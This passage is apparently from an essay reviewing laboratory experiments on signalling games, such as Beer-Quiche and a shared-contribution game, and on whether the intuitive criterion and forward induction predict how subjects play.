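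A result from outside the usual refinement games goes the other way. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) studied contributions to a shared project that is worth little, something or a lot, each with probability one third. The sender knows the value and decides whether to contribute. The receiver sees the decision and then makes his own. The sender should refuse if the value is low and contribute if it is high, whatever the receiver does, so the only difficult case is the middle one:

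| Sender's choice, middle value | Receiver refuses | Receiver contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 40 | 70 |
| Contribute | 30 | 60 |

A sender who thinks the receiver is equally likely to follow or not expects 55 from refusing and 45 from contributing. In the game's only equilibrium, the sender contributes because the receiver will follow a contribution but not a refusal. He gets 60, compared with 40 if he refused. In the first round, three quarters of senders in the middle case contributed, and 69% of receivers who saw a contribution followed it. These figures hardly changed over 18 rounds.

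People can therefore work out what a message will reveal without having to learn it. But the game is easy, since two of the three types have an obvious choice and there is only one equilibrium. Suehiro suggests that people reason when a game is simple enough and fall back on trial and error when it has many options or several equilibria. This fits the experiments, in which play matched equilibrium at once in the contribution game, within four to six rounds in Brandts and Holt's games, and only after dozens of rounds in the pricing game. Refinements matter only in games with several equilibria, so if Suehiro is right, they apply where people are least likely to reason.

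Suehiro nonetheless defends the intuitive criterion against Brandts and Holt. The criterion concerns players who expect the quiche outcome and, since nobody drinks beer, must rely on their own judgement about who would. In the second game, senders chose beer 31 times in the first six rounds, so the receivers' later beliefs about beer drinkers probably came from experience, unlike in the situation Cho and Kreps analysed.

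This is a fair point about what the theory says, but it limits the theory's use, because real conventions have histories too. The quiche outcome also showed no sign of unravelling once subjects had reached it. Surly senders drank beer 20 times in the first six rounds and 7 times in the last six. With quiche safe from a duel, beer would have been better for them only if the risk of a duel after beer was below one in six, and receivers duelled 9 of the last 16 beer drinkers. A longer experiment might have turned out differently. Patient senders in Fudenberg and He's learning model would keep trying beer, but they play far more than 12 rounds.

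Play depends on what subjects have the chance to learn. Fudenberg and Vespa (2019), in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, had senders with two possible types choose between going in and staying out. In one treatment each sender drew a new type every period, and in the other each kept a single type throughout and so learned only how receivers treated that type. Learning theory predicts that some senders in the second treatment may stay out indefinitely, because they never find out that they would do better by going in. As predicted, more senders stayed out when types were fixed. Reasoning about deviations would not predict this difference, since the payoffs and the odds of each type were the same in both treatments.

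Forward induction, the principle behind the criterion, also predicted behaviour poorly in a related game between firms. In *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003), firms pay for production capacity and can recover only part of the cost. Forward induction implies that an established firm should read a rival's spending as a sign that the rival means to stay, but in the experiment the established firm tended to keep the market.

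### The size of the cost

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the size of the message preference. A direct test would run Beer-Quiche several times with the same stake and prior, shrinking the preference from half the stake to a hundredth of it while the equilibria and the criterion's prediction stay the same. No such experiment is known as of late 2026. Brandts and Holt's 1993 paper comes closest, because it changes payoffs without changing the equilibria, but it studies the path of play and does not scale down a cost.

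Two other studies suggest that the size of payoff differences would matter. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* put firms that know their own value in a market with investors who don't, and let the firms burn money as a signal. The equilibrium dominance criterion often failed when another equilibrium was better for everyone, much as in Schmidt and Buell's experiment on firms and investors. The equilibrium that subjects reached seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn by breaking away and signalling successfully, whereas under the criterion any positive gain is enough.

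The other study, *Comparative statics of a signaling game* (1996), concerns mixed outcomes. When wimps are in the majority, the share of them who drink beer in equilibrium depends on the prior and the receiver's payoffs, not on how much they dislike beer. The study compared this kind of prediction with a model in which players respond to what they have seen opponents do. Both models fitted the average frequencies of play. But when the experimenters changed the payoffs, people reacted mainly to changes in their own payoffs and less to changes in their opponent's, the reverse of what the equilibrium implies. If Beer-Quiche subjects behaved the same way, a nastier beer would put off more wimps, and a slightly nasty beer would put off hardly any.

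The adjustment story depends on size even in the original game, where 90% of senders are surly. Suppose each type picks its favourite breakfast with probability *f* in the early rounds and the other breakfast otherwise. Among 100 senders, 10*f* wimps and 90(1 − *f*) surly senders eat quiche, so receivers have a reason to duel quiche eaters only if *f* is at least 0.9. With two thirds of senders surly, as in Brandts and Holt's games, the threshold falls to two thirds, and early play in their first game was well above that. In the second game, surly senders chose quiche 61% of the time and wimps chose beer 52% of the time, which may be why subjects took longer to settle.

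At the rate Banks and colleagues paid, a preference of 1 point is worth 25 cents and a preference of 0.01 is worth a quarter of a cent. Few people would bother to choose their favourite breakfast nine times in ten for a quarter of a cent. Most quiche eaters would then be surly, so receivers would leave everyone alone and wimps would have no reason to give up quiche. As long as people chose this carelessly, adjustment would lead to a mix of beer and quiche with no duels. The intuitive criterion, however, rules out everything but the beer outcome at either amount.
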